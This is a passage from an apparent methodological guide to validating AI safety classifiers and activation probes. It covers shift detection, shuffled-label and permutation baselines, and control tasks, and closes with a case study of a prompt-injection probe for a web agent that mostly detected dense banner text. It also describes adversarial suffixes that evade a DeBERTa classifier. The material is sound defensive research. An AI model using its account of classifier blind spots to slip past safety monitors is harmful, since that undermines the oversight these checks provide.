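1. Read the features with the largest weights and the texts that the discriminator assigns most confidently to the new dataset.
2. Look for traces of formatting or data collection, such as templates, line endings or truncation. Remove them from both datasets and run the discriminator again.
3. Label a random sample of the new data under the deployer's policy.
4. Run the safety classifier on that sample at its fixed threshold and compare its error rates with those on the original test set.

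The first step is easy when the features are words, but the dimensions of an embedding have no obvious meaning. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to read samples from two datasets and propose a description of the difference, such as "is military-related". A second model then checked how often each description held on a larger sample. On 54 classification tasks, the best version produced a description similar to the human one 76% of the time.

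Sparse autoencoders are another way to find readable features. These networks convert a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites one such feature that distinguished human from AI writing but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation.

Formatting differences can affect a safety classifier too. Tehabsim and colleagues found an example in MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. Three of the reference prompts for Llama-2 were formatting artefacts. Across 50 random draws of the reference set, MTK ranked one family of attacks better when the set contained more of these artefacts (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts made the ranking worse. Before dismissing a formatting difference as harmless, a validator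 should compare the classifier's scores with and without it.

Rabanser and colleagues approximated the accuracy on the new data by labelling only the examples that the discriminator classified most confidently, about 0.1% to 1% of the total. But the discriminator selects these examples for being unusual, so the classifier's error rate on them can differ from its error rate on ordinary traffic. A random sample avoids this problem. If the classifier flags 20 of 400 random benign messages, the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 400 messages would contain about four attacks, far too few to estimate the true-positive rate, so the validator has to find or write more.

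If the labelled sample confirms that performance has dropped, the discriminator can help explain why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for measuring errors on the kinds of examples that both datasets contain. Let *d*(*x*) be the discriminator's estimated probability that text *x* comes from the new dataset, after training on balanced data. The method gives each old text the weight *d*(*x*) and each new text the weight 1 − *d*(*x*). Texts whose origin is obvious get almost no weight, so the method measures errors mainly on texts that could plausibly have come from either dataset.

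Suppose a safety classifier has these error rates:

| Texts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Old test set | 4% |
| Old texts, weighted toward the overlap | 6% |
| New texts, weighted toward the overlap | 11% |
| New dataset | 15% |

The total increase is 11 percentage points. Two points arise because the overlap contains more of the difficult texts that were already in the old data, and retraining with more weight on those texts may help. Five arise because similar texts have different labels in the new data, so the developer may need to relabel the training set. The other four come from texts that were rare or absent before, and the developer needs to collect more of them.

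When the discriminator is almost perfect, as with the AUC of 0.998 for AdvBench, the old and new data hardly overlap, so the result depends on a handful of texts. Reweighting the whole old test set to resemble the new data fails for the same reason. An average can also hide a large loss for one group of users. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a related method that searches for such groups.

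### Tests for harmful shift

Several methods try to detect, without labels for the new data, only the shifts that damage a classifier. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced one called the Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They reasoned that if the training data determine how to label the new texts, every classifier that fits the training data well should label those texts the same way. If a second classifier fits the training data equally well but contradicts the first on the new texts, the first classifier's answers there are unreliable.

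For a classifier with two classes, the test works as follows:

1. Take *n* unlabelled texts from the new data.
2. Train a second classifier of the same type on the original training set plus the *n* new texts, giving each new text the opposite of the original classifier's answer. Weight each new text by 1/(*n* + 1), so that contradicting all *n* of them is worth less than one correct answer on the training set.
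3. Remove the texts on which the two classifiers disagree and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat until there are five classifiers or no texts remain.
4. Compute the share of the *n* texts on which at least one new classifier contradicted the original.
5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with *n* unused texts from the original distribution. Report a harmful shift if the share for the new data is higher than in 95% of these runs.

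The Detectron can work with very few examples. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. With ten images, it detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary discriminator test. With 50 images, the figures were 96% and 59%. On heart-disease records from 50 patients, the discriminator did better, detecting 98% of shifts compared with the Detectron's 82%. A version of the Detectron that uses the uncertainty of the predictions instead of the disagreement rate detected all of them.

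All of these shifts reduced the original classifier's accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether the Detectron also flags harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that earlier tests offer no guarantee against such false alarms. Their method, D3M, provides one under certain assumptions. It samples many variants of the classifier's last layer and measures how much their predictions differ from the original classifier's.

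D3M raised few alarms on a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little or no accuracy in later years. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, lost accuracy when other age groups were added to the test data, and D3M detected the shift. D3M's results varied more between runs than the Detectron's, though. With 50 patients from the heart-disease data, it detected 69% of shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

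*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports less encouraging results for another test of this type. It covers four datasets, including bank marketing and credit default records, on which accuracy fell too little to count as harmful. Five general shift detectors raised alarms on all four, and so did at least one of the two versions of the test for harmful shift. Much of the shift involved examples that the classifier labelled correctly.

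*Suitability Filter* (2025) instead compares signals from the classifier on the new data with those on a labelled test set. None of these methods can replace labelling because a test without labels can find only changes in the inputs, as Ginsberg and colleagues note. The Detectron needs up to 505 short training runs for the first check. These take little compute for a probe but a lot for a large guard model.

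### What a pass can miss

A discriminator may stay near 0.5 because it has too little data. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an LLM judge tried to distinguish 30 real course reviews from 30 synthetic ones. Its accuracy in the final round was 43.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.6% to 55.9%. The researchers had decided in advance to call the two sets equivalent only if the accuracy was within 10 percentage points of chance, and this interval was too wide to show that. The judge also called 56 of the 60 reviews real, including every synthetic one. A judge that gives almost the same answer every time will score near 50% on balanced data, even if the two sets are very different.

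A validator who wants to claim that two datasets are similar should first choose a margin around 50% accuracy, then check that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. If the observed accuracy is exactly 50%, a margin of 5 points requires about 400 held-out texts, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400. Even then, the interval applies only to this discriminator, and a better one might still find a large difference.

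Rare attacks are especially easy to miss. If a new type of attack makes up 0.5% of traffic and the rest matches the test set, even a discriminator that recognizes every such attack has an accuracy of only 50.25%. By the power formula, detecting this difference from chance 80% of the time takes about 250,000 held-out texts. Similarly, in image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method with 1,000 test images detected 84% of shifts that affected all the images but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them. Detection also depends on the type of data. When *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated these experiments, three tests detected every combined change in image quality and class shares among handwritten digits, but only about 60% among photographs of objects and animals.

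The representation can also hide the difference. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes attacks that add a string of text designed to fool a DeBERTa safety classifier. The 18 attacks that fit into the classifier's input scored about 0.01 on average, which is indistinguishable from safe prompts. The same strings did not fool Llama Guard, whose average score rose from 0.05 on the reference prompts to 0.78 on the attacks. Running the comparison on a second classifier's scores, or on the text itself, could therefore reveal a shift that the first classifier's scores hide.

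A discriminator that compares only the texts in two datasets cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts and a classifier that labels all of them correctly. The company then adopts a policy that reverses the correct label for 200 of the prompts. The classifier's accuracy falls to 80%, but the texts in the old and new datasets are identical, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

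Adding the safety label to the discriminator's input exposes the change. For the 200 relabelled prompts, the text and label together identify the dataset, but for the other 800 the discriminator can do no better than chance. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Maia Polo and colleagues test for such changes by training a model to predict the label from the text. They replace the new dataset's labels with random draws from the model's predictions and check whether the real labels produce a larger difference between the datasets. The test's false-alarm rate is reliable only if the model predicts the labels well. A simpler method is to have annotators label the same few hundred texts under both policies and count the disagreements.

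A discriminator also cannot detect a spurious signal that is equally common in both datasets. If the developer splits the earlier corpus of jailbreaks and office emails at random, the email header is as common in the training set as in the test set. The discriminator's AUC is then about 0.5, even though a classifier that relies entirely on the header gets a perfect score.

Any random split should pass the discriminator check, because shuffling gives each text the same chance of ending up in the training set regardless of its content. This leaves no systematic difference for the discriminator to learn. The same holds for a grouped split if the discriminator's own training and held-out data also keep the groups together. At a significance level of 5%, about one correct split in twenty will fail by chance. A clear failure suggests a mistake, such as cleaning only one part of the data or using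 a split that was never random. Rabanser and colleagues found the second problem in MNIST. To find a shortcut like the email header, a validator has to compare the source datasets within the corpus, as Fomin did for attack prompts.

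## Running a shuffled-label baseline

A discriminator does not use the safety labels, so it cannot show whether a classifier learned anything from them. To test this, a validator can permute the labels at random, repeat the training, and measure the classifier's score when the labels carry no information. Three experiments fit this description, and they differ in which labels they change and in the null hypothesis, which is the assumption a validator would have reason to doubt if the classifier scored high on real labels and low on random ones.

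| Experiment | Labels that change | Labels used for scoring | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | training labels only | true test labels | the classifier has no source of information about the true labels except the training labels |
| Permutation test | all labels, many times over | permuted labels | the labels are independent of the texts |
| Control task | all labels, replaced by one fixed random label per word or other repeated unit | control labels | the real labels are no easier to predict than random labels attached to the same units |

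The first row is an exception to that definition, because there a high score on random labels is evidence against the null hypothesis. None of the three can detect a spurious signal such as the email header, because permuting the labels also breaks the link between header and label.

### Shuffling only the training labels

1. Permute the labels of the training texts and leave the texts themselves unchanged.
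2. Repeat the whole training procedure from its original starting point.
3. Compute the AUC against the true labels of the test set.
4. Repeat with new permutations and average the results.

The average AUC across permutations should be close to 0.5. If the training set contains equally many harmful and benign texts, every permutation of the labels has an equally likely counterpart with the two labels swapped. A training procedure that treats both classes alike will rank the test texts in reverse order when trained on the swapped labels. This turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, so each pair of permutations averages 0.5.

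An average well above 0.5 means that the classifier is getting information about the true labels from something other than the shuffled training labels. For example, a developer might start from a guard model already fine-tuned on the same data, and a short run on permuted labels would not erase what it had learned. Simple bugs can also raise the average, such as an evaluation script that loads the weights from the real run, or code that permutes a copy of the labels but trains on the original.

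The AUC on the training set is useless for this check because it can reach 1.0 on permuted labels. Consider a linear probe on activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions and a training set of 2,000 texts. To fit every label exactly, the probe needs weights *w* that satisfy one equation per text,

*w* · *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a benign one. With 4,096 unknowns and 2,000 equations, a solution exists for any set of labels, as long as the activation vectors are linearly independent. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves a general result of this kind for linear models with more parameters than examples. The fitted weights still say nothing about new texts, so the test AUC stays at chance on average.

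Zhang and colleagues made the same observation about deep networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Standard image classifiers trained on random labels made no errors on the training set and performed at chance on the test set. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels, and the networks could even fit images made of random pixels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. On the classical account, a model generalizes well because it can represent only fairly simple rules, so it should fail to fit random labels. These networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, yet had low test error when trained on real labels.

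### How much the score varies by chance

Suppose a test set contains *n*₁ harmful and *n*₀ benign texts, and the classifier's scores are unrelated to the labels. If the texts are independent and no scores are tied, the AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

SD = √( (*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₀) ).

For 20 harmful and 200 benign texts, this is √(221/48,000) ≈ 0.068.

| Harmful texts | Benign texts | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of AUCs |
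|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.068 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.065 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The smaller class largely determines the spread of the shuffled-label AUC, so adding benign texts to a test set with 20 attacks barely reduces it. With a single shuffle on such a test set, an AUC of 0.60 doesn't indicate a fault, nor does 0.50 rule one out. Averaging 100 independent shuffles cuts the standard error tenfold, to about 0.007.

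The spread can be much larger when the validator permutes only the training labels. For example, a classifier trained on the earlier corpus of jailbreaks and office emails might use only one feature, whether a text has an email header. A random permutation will probably give the jailbreaks slightly more or slightly fewer than half of the "attack" labels. If they get more, the classifier ranks every jailbreak above every email and has an AUC of 1.0 on the true test labels. If they get fewer, its AUC is 0. The average over many shuffles is still 0.5, but almost every individual shuffle looks alarming. Real classifiers use more features and give less extreme results, but the same thing can happen to some degree whenever the two classes form distinct clusters. A validator should therefore check the average and also check that the individual scores fall on both sides of 0.5.

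### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows whether the real score is higher than chance would explain. The validator permutes all the labels, repeats every step that uses them, and scores the held-out texts against their permuted labels. If *r* of *B* permutations score at least as high as the real run, the p-value is (1 + *r*)/(*B* + 1), as it was for the discriminator. But each permutation now requires training a new classifier, which takes little compute for a probe and a lot for a guard model.

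In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why the formula adds 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the real run is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 runs, so it comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). The more obvious estimate, *r*/*B*, produces too many false alarms. With 20 permutations and a threshold of 0.05, it reports an effect whenever *r* is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact if every permutation produces a different labelling and none reproduces the original. Software usually draws permutations independently, so some may repeat, which makes the p-value slightly too large.

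Golland and Fischl proposed a shuffled-label test in 2003 for classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans, where the data have many dimensions but few examples. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied the test more generally and added a second one, which keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the values of each feature separately within each class. Its null hypothesis is that the features are independent within each class.

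Suppose every attack contains both "ignore" and "instructions", while half of the benign texts contain only the first word and half only the second. A classifier that flags texts with both words makes no mistakes. After the validator shuffles the occurrences of each word separately among the benign texts, about a quarter of them contain both words, and the classifier wrongly flags them. The drop in its score shows that it had used the combination of words. In data where the words occur independently within each class, the same shuffling would not lower the score of a classifier that adds up evidence from single words.

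Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, shows how wide the chance distribution can be in a small dataset. The classifiers are linear models on the outputs of pretrained networks, applied to electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity in the brain. One classifier separated 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy controls with an AUC of 0.860. Over 100 permutations of the diagnoses, the AUC averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114, so an AUC of 0.70 would have been unremarkable. No permutation reached 0.860, so *p* = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. A similar classifier for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUC of 0.670 with *p* = 0.099, which is only weak evidence that it did better than chance.

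The formula for the standard deviation gives only 0.073 for 36 and 29 people. Cross-validation probably accounts for some of the difference. The folds share most of their training data, so if the permuted labels happen to correlate with a strong feature of the recordings, the scores of several folds rise together. The formula is useful for planning a test set, but a validator should estimate the spread of a cross-validated score from the permutations.

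### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much of a probe's score could come from memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Unlike with an ordinary shuffle, a probe can score well on the test set, because most words in it also occur in training.

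Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large neural network can memorize almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo's activations represent. Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

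Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which would help a probe that memorizes.

Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had indicated the opposite.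 The paper questions the assumption that a high control score reflects only the probe and not the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and finds that this requires less tuning of the probe.

A control task for a safety classifier needs a unit that appears in both training and test data. Whole prompts usually don't work, because if each prompt gets its own random label and no prompt appears in both sets, memorizing labels doesn't help at test time and the control is just another shuffled baseline. In the data of Jeon and colleagues, each question has many responses, so the question could serve as the unit. A validator would give each question a random label and split the responses at random between training and test data. The control AUC would then show how much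 a classifier can gain by remembering questions. If the split were grouped by question, the AUC should fall to about 0.5.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) groups hidden states by position in its random-label controls. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probes' AUC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.263, and with LLaMA 3.1 8B the average gap was 0.284, so the probes had learned something besides position.

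A shuffled-label control can also expose a misleading metric. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the answers to simple word tasks from the activations of six language models. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked tokens. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes scored 82% to 88%, depending on the model. Control probes trained on shuffled answers scored 88% to 99%, and did at least as well as the original probes on every model.

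Memorizing could not explain these control scores, because no test object had appeared in training. But a probe can score about 88% by ranking the same ten colours first for every object, because so few colours are common. Nadaf rejected all six apparent successes because they fell short of the minimum selectivity of 0.05 he had set. By contrast, on a task where the answer was a word's first letter, the best probe for one model scored 91% and its control only 35%. Accuracy on unbalanced safety data has the same weakness, because a classifier trained on shuffled labels can score well by always predicting the larger class.

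### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to choose features or layers using the real labels and permute only afterward. Suppose a validator trains a probe on each of 32 layers and reports the highest test AUC. With 20 harmful and 200 benign test texts, the best of 32 independent probes would have an AUC of about 0.64 even if the labels were meaningless. (Layers of the same model are correlated, so the real figure would be lower.) If the permuted runs use only the winning layer, they average 0.50, which makes the 0.64 look like a real effect. Repeating the search over all the layers in each permuted run corrects this, because the best score from each run then also averages about 0.64.

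The same applies to tuning. If the developer tried 20 settings on the real labels, each permuted run should try them too. In one of Zare's tests, every permuted run refitted the whole pipeline within each fold, including the steps that compress and rescale the data. The control probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead reused the regularization penalty chosen for the real probes. This saves computation, but the penalty may not suit the control labels, which could make selectivity look higher than it is.

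Shuffling individual rows is wrong when whole conversations share a label, and a suspiciously narrow spread of shuffled scores is the sign of this mistake. In Zare's data, another classifier labelled each of 11,267 four-second EEG segments from 59 people as one of the two forms of dementia, with an AUC of 0.687. When Zare permuted the diagnoses by person, the shuffled AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.090, and the p-value was 0.0198. If Zare had permuted the segments separately, the standard deviation would have been about 0.006, and the same AUC would have seemed more than 30 standard deviations above chance.

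The general rule is to permute labels at the level at which they were assigned, which is not always the group. In a dataset of epilepsy patients, each person contributed segments from both during and between seizures, so Zare permuted the labels within each patient. If following this rule leaves only four harmful and four benign conversations to permute, there are 70 possible arrangements, and the p-value can't fall below 1/70 ≈ 0.014 however many times the validator shuffles.

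Running too few permutations also limits how low a p-value can go. Four of Zare's six tests had a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 permutations, so they can't be ranked by strength of evidence.

The limit matters more when a validator runs many tests, because some will look significant by chance. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave language models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. To check that the numbers in a problem didn't reveal whether it was possible, they trained two types of classifier on six sets of problems and ran a permutation test on each of the twelve results. One classifier had an AUC of 0.72 and a p-value of 0.0089, which would be convincing on its own. But if twelve independent tests are run where there is no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value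 below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

They applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. This raised the smallest p-value from 0.0089 to 12 × 0.0089 ≈ 0.11, which is no longer significant. They still added a caveat to the results for that set of problems, because the sets were too small to rule out a weak cue. Their p-values are also approximate, because the real score was the median of ten rounds of cross-validation, while each permuted score came from a single round.

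Yang and Wang used 10,000 permutations per test. In an earlier run they used 50, which made the smallest possible p-value 1/51 ≈ 0.02. Multiplying by twelve to correct for the twelve tests gives 0.24, so no result could have been significant, however strong the cue. Each of the twelve tests needs at least 239 permutations before the smallest corrected p-value can reach 0.05. Using *r*/*B* to get around this limit is worse, because it can give p-values of exactly zero, which the correction leaves at zero. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 30,000 tests with 1,000 permutations each would produce about 30 of these by chance alone.

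## What a shuffled-label result shows and misses

A shuffled-label baseline can reveal faults in how a developer trains and scores a classifier, but not a shortcut. If the average score on shuffled labels is well above chance, the validator should distrust the real score until someone finds the cause. If the average is near 0.5 and the real score is much higher, the real score depends on a link between the texts and their labels. The baseline can't distinguish a genuine link from a spurious one, because shuffling breaks both.

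### Faults that raise the shuffled score

The two main versions of the baseline expose different faults. The table shows the average AUC to expect from each.

| Fault | Only training labels shuffled, true test labels | All labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model has already seen the labelled data | above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| The code trains on the original labels by mistake | above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
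| Each run picks the layer with the best test score | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Copies of a text are in both training and test sets | about 0.5 | above 0.5 if copies share a shuffled label |
| An email header gives the label away | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

A shuffled-label test can easily miss duplicates shared between the training and test sets. If every row gets its own random label, the labels of two copies of a text match only by chance, so memorizing one doesn't help the classifier predict the other. To detect duplicates, the validator has to give all copies of a text the same shuffled label. Suppose a tenth of the test texts also occur in the training set, and the classifier memorizes their labels and scores them more extremely than the rest. The shuffled AUC is then 1 − 0.9²/2 ≈ 0.60 if copies share a label, but 0.50 if each row is labeled separately.

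### Shuffling within each source

A corpus might have 1,000 texts from each of two sources, with attacks making up 95% of the first source and 5% of the second. A classifier that uses only the source to score texts gives every text from the first source the same high score and every text from the second the same low one. If we draw one attack and one benign text at random, the probability that the attack comes from the first source and the benign text from the second is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The probability that both come from the same source, and so tie, is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95.

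After a full shuffle, about 50% of the examples in each source are labeled as attacks, so the source no longer predicts the label and the average AUC is 0.5. The classifier passes the check even though it has learned nothing about attacks.

A restricted shuffle permutes labels only within groups, in this case within each source. The first source still has 950 "attack" labels and the second still has 50, but within each source the labels are assigned to texts at random. A classifier retrained on these labels can still learn to tell the sources apart, and its AUC is 0.95. The classifier trained on the real labels scores no higher, so there is no evidence that it uses anything except the source.

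Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, developed this comparison for medical classifiers, where a patient's age or sex can play the same role as the source. The method shuffles the training and test labels separately within each group, retrains the classifier, scores it on the shuffled test labels, and repeats. In one simulation, the features depended on the confounder but not on the disease, and the real AUC of about 0.75 was well inside the range of scores from the within-group shuffles (p = 0.59). In another, the features depended on both. The shuffled scores were near 0.9, but the real AUC was about 0.98 (p < 0.0001), so the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

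A restricted shuffle tests only the feature that defines the groups, so the validator has to name the suspected shortcut in advance. The validator can combine several features, for example by making a separate group for each source and length band. Chaibub Neto warns that overly wide bands make the test underestimate the confounding. If one band covers all prompts from 100 to 5,000 tokens, shuffling within it destroys most of the link between length and label, and a classifier that relies on length looks better than it is.

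### A high restricted score is not proof of a shortcut

Chaibub Neto originally proposed the average restricted score as a measure of how much of the confounder a classifier had learned. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) showed that this measure can be badly wrong. Ferrari and colleagues simulated data in which the supposed confounder gave the classifier nothing to exploit, so the restricted AUC should have stayed at 0.5, but it rose steadily as they strengthened the link between confounder and label.

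The two-source corpus shows why. Suppose a classifier recognizes attacks perfectly but cannot tell the sources apart. Of the 1,000 real attacks, 950 are in the first source, where 95% of texts have an "attack" label after the restricted shuffle. The other 50 are in the second source, where 5% do. So 905 of the 1,000 attacks still have the right label, as do 905 of the 1,000 benign texts. The classifier can therefore learn to recognize attacks from the shuffled labels, and its AUC measured against those labels is 0.905.

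| What the classifier can read | Real labels | Full shuffle | Restricted shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Content only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The last two classifiers have high restricted scores but need no shortcut. They differ from the first in the gap between their real and restricted scores.

Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, derived the size of this bias. Let ρ be the correlation between source and label, *c* the direct effect of the source on a feature, and *g* the direct effect of the label. For a linear model with standardized variables, the covariance between feature and label is

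real labels: *g* + *c*ρ
restricted shuffle, on average: *c*ρ + *g*ρ².

Here *c*ρ is the spurious part, and *g*ρ² is the genuine signal that remains after the shuffle. The gap between the two lines is *g*(1 − ρ²). The comparison works as a test because this gap is zero when the feature has no genuine link to the label. But the gap also shrinks as ρ approaches 1, however strong the genuine link is. In the example ρ is 0.9, so the gap contains only 19% of the genuine signal.

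When every source contains a single class, ρ is 1 and the gap is always zero. In the earlier corpus of jailbreaks and office emails, a restricted shuffle would exchange "attack" labels among jailbreaks and "benign" labels among emails, so no example's label would change. Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main evaluation have this problem.

If each source contains both classes, a validator can also check the original classifier without retraining it. The validator first computes the AUC separately within each source. A classifier that uses only the source has an AUC of 0.5 in both, while one that recognizes attacks has a high AUC in both. The validator then compares the scores of texts with the same label from different sources. If benign texts from the first source score much higher than those from the second, the classifier may be using the source, or the first source's benign texts may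 resemble attacks more closely.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend formal tests of this second kind as part of a replacement for the average restricted score. They applied the tests to classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone data, with age as the confounder. A common correction uses regression to remove each feature's dependence on age, but the tests showed that a classifier trained on the corrected features had still learned age.

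### Restricted shuffles on a language model's activations

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a restricted shuffle, one of the controls described earlier, which permutes labels only among hidden states at the same position in the model's reasoning. The restricted AUC averaged 0.552 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.532 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.836 and 0.796 on the real labels. Position can therefore explain only a small part of the average score, though it matters more on some of the 25 tasks. On multistep arithmetic, LLaMA's restricted AUC was about 0.70 and its real AUC 0.88. On causal judgement, Qwen's real AUC was only 0.52, so there was little above-chance performance to explain. Because the shuffle controls only for position, the results don't rule out other shortcuts, such as a preference for tokens that are digits.

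### A probe with an AUC of 0.998

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, describe a probe that passed a shuffled-label check and then failed a more specific one. The probe was meant to detect prompt injections in a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing the next action. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text, and 80 recorded web tasks of 3 to 24 steps from the Mind2Web benchmark.

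Each task had an injection at one step. The injection was a banner on the screenshot in one version, and text in the page's accessibility tree (a text description of the page's elements) or in a tool's output in the others. At every step, the model received the recorded correct actions as its history, so its own earlier mistakes could not affect the comparison.

Each version had its own linear probe, trained on 107,520 activation values per step from six layers. The training set had 48 tasks. The test set had 20 tasks, with 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones. The AUC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for accessibility text and 0.771 for tool outputs.

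Li and colleagues then retrained the banner probe on shuffled labels. Its AUC was 1.000 on the shuffled training labels but 0.492 on the true test labels, so memorizing training examples is an unlikely explanation for the original probe's 0.998. The check could still have missed a small leak, because with 20 attacks and 200 clean steps, a single shuffled score can easily fall anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63.

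The shuffle also could not show whether the probe had detected a malicious instruction or just a banner. A restricted shuffle would not have helped, because only the injected steps had banners. Li and colleagues instead placed three kinds of harmless banner on the same screenshots, in the same position and colours as the attacks, and scored them with the original probe. One kind contained the attack's characters in scrambled order, one contained a harmless command of similar length, and one had no text.

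| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of attacks against this banner | Pairs in which the attack scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 | 55% |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 | 90% |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 100% |

The probe separated banners of scrambled text from clean steps as well as it separated attack banners from clean steps, and it could not reliably tell the two kinds of banner apart. It most likely responded mainly to dense text in a banner. It gave much lower scores to banners without text, so it wasn't simply detecting a coloured rectangle.

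An earlier control made the probe look more specific to attacks than it was. The probe barely separated harmless banners, such as cookie notices and sale announcements, from clean steps (AUC 0.537), but these banners also differed from the attacks in colour and length. Once Li and colleagues matched those properties, harmless commands scored almost as high as attacks.

The probe may still respond partly to meaning. It ranked the attack above the harmless command in 18 of 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. But the pairs repeat the same five comparisons, because there were only five attack messages, each matched with one harmless command. The result for scrambled text is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.327 to 0.647, and the scrambled banners keep the attacks' punctuation and capital letters, which the probe might respond to. Li and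 colleagues added the matched banners after seeing the 0.998 result and describe the analysis as exploratory. Confirming its findings would require new tasks and many more harmless commands.

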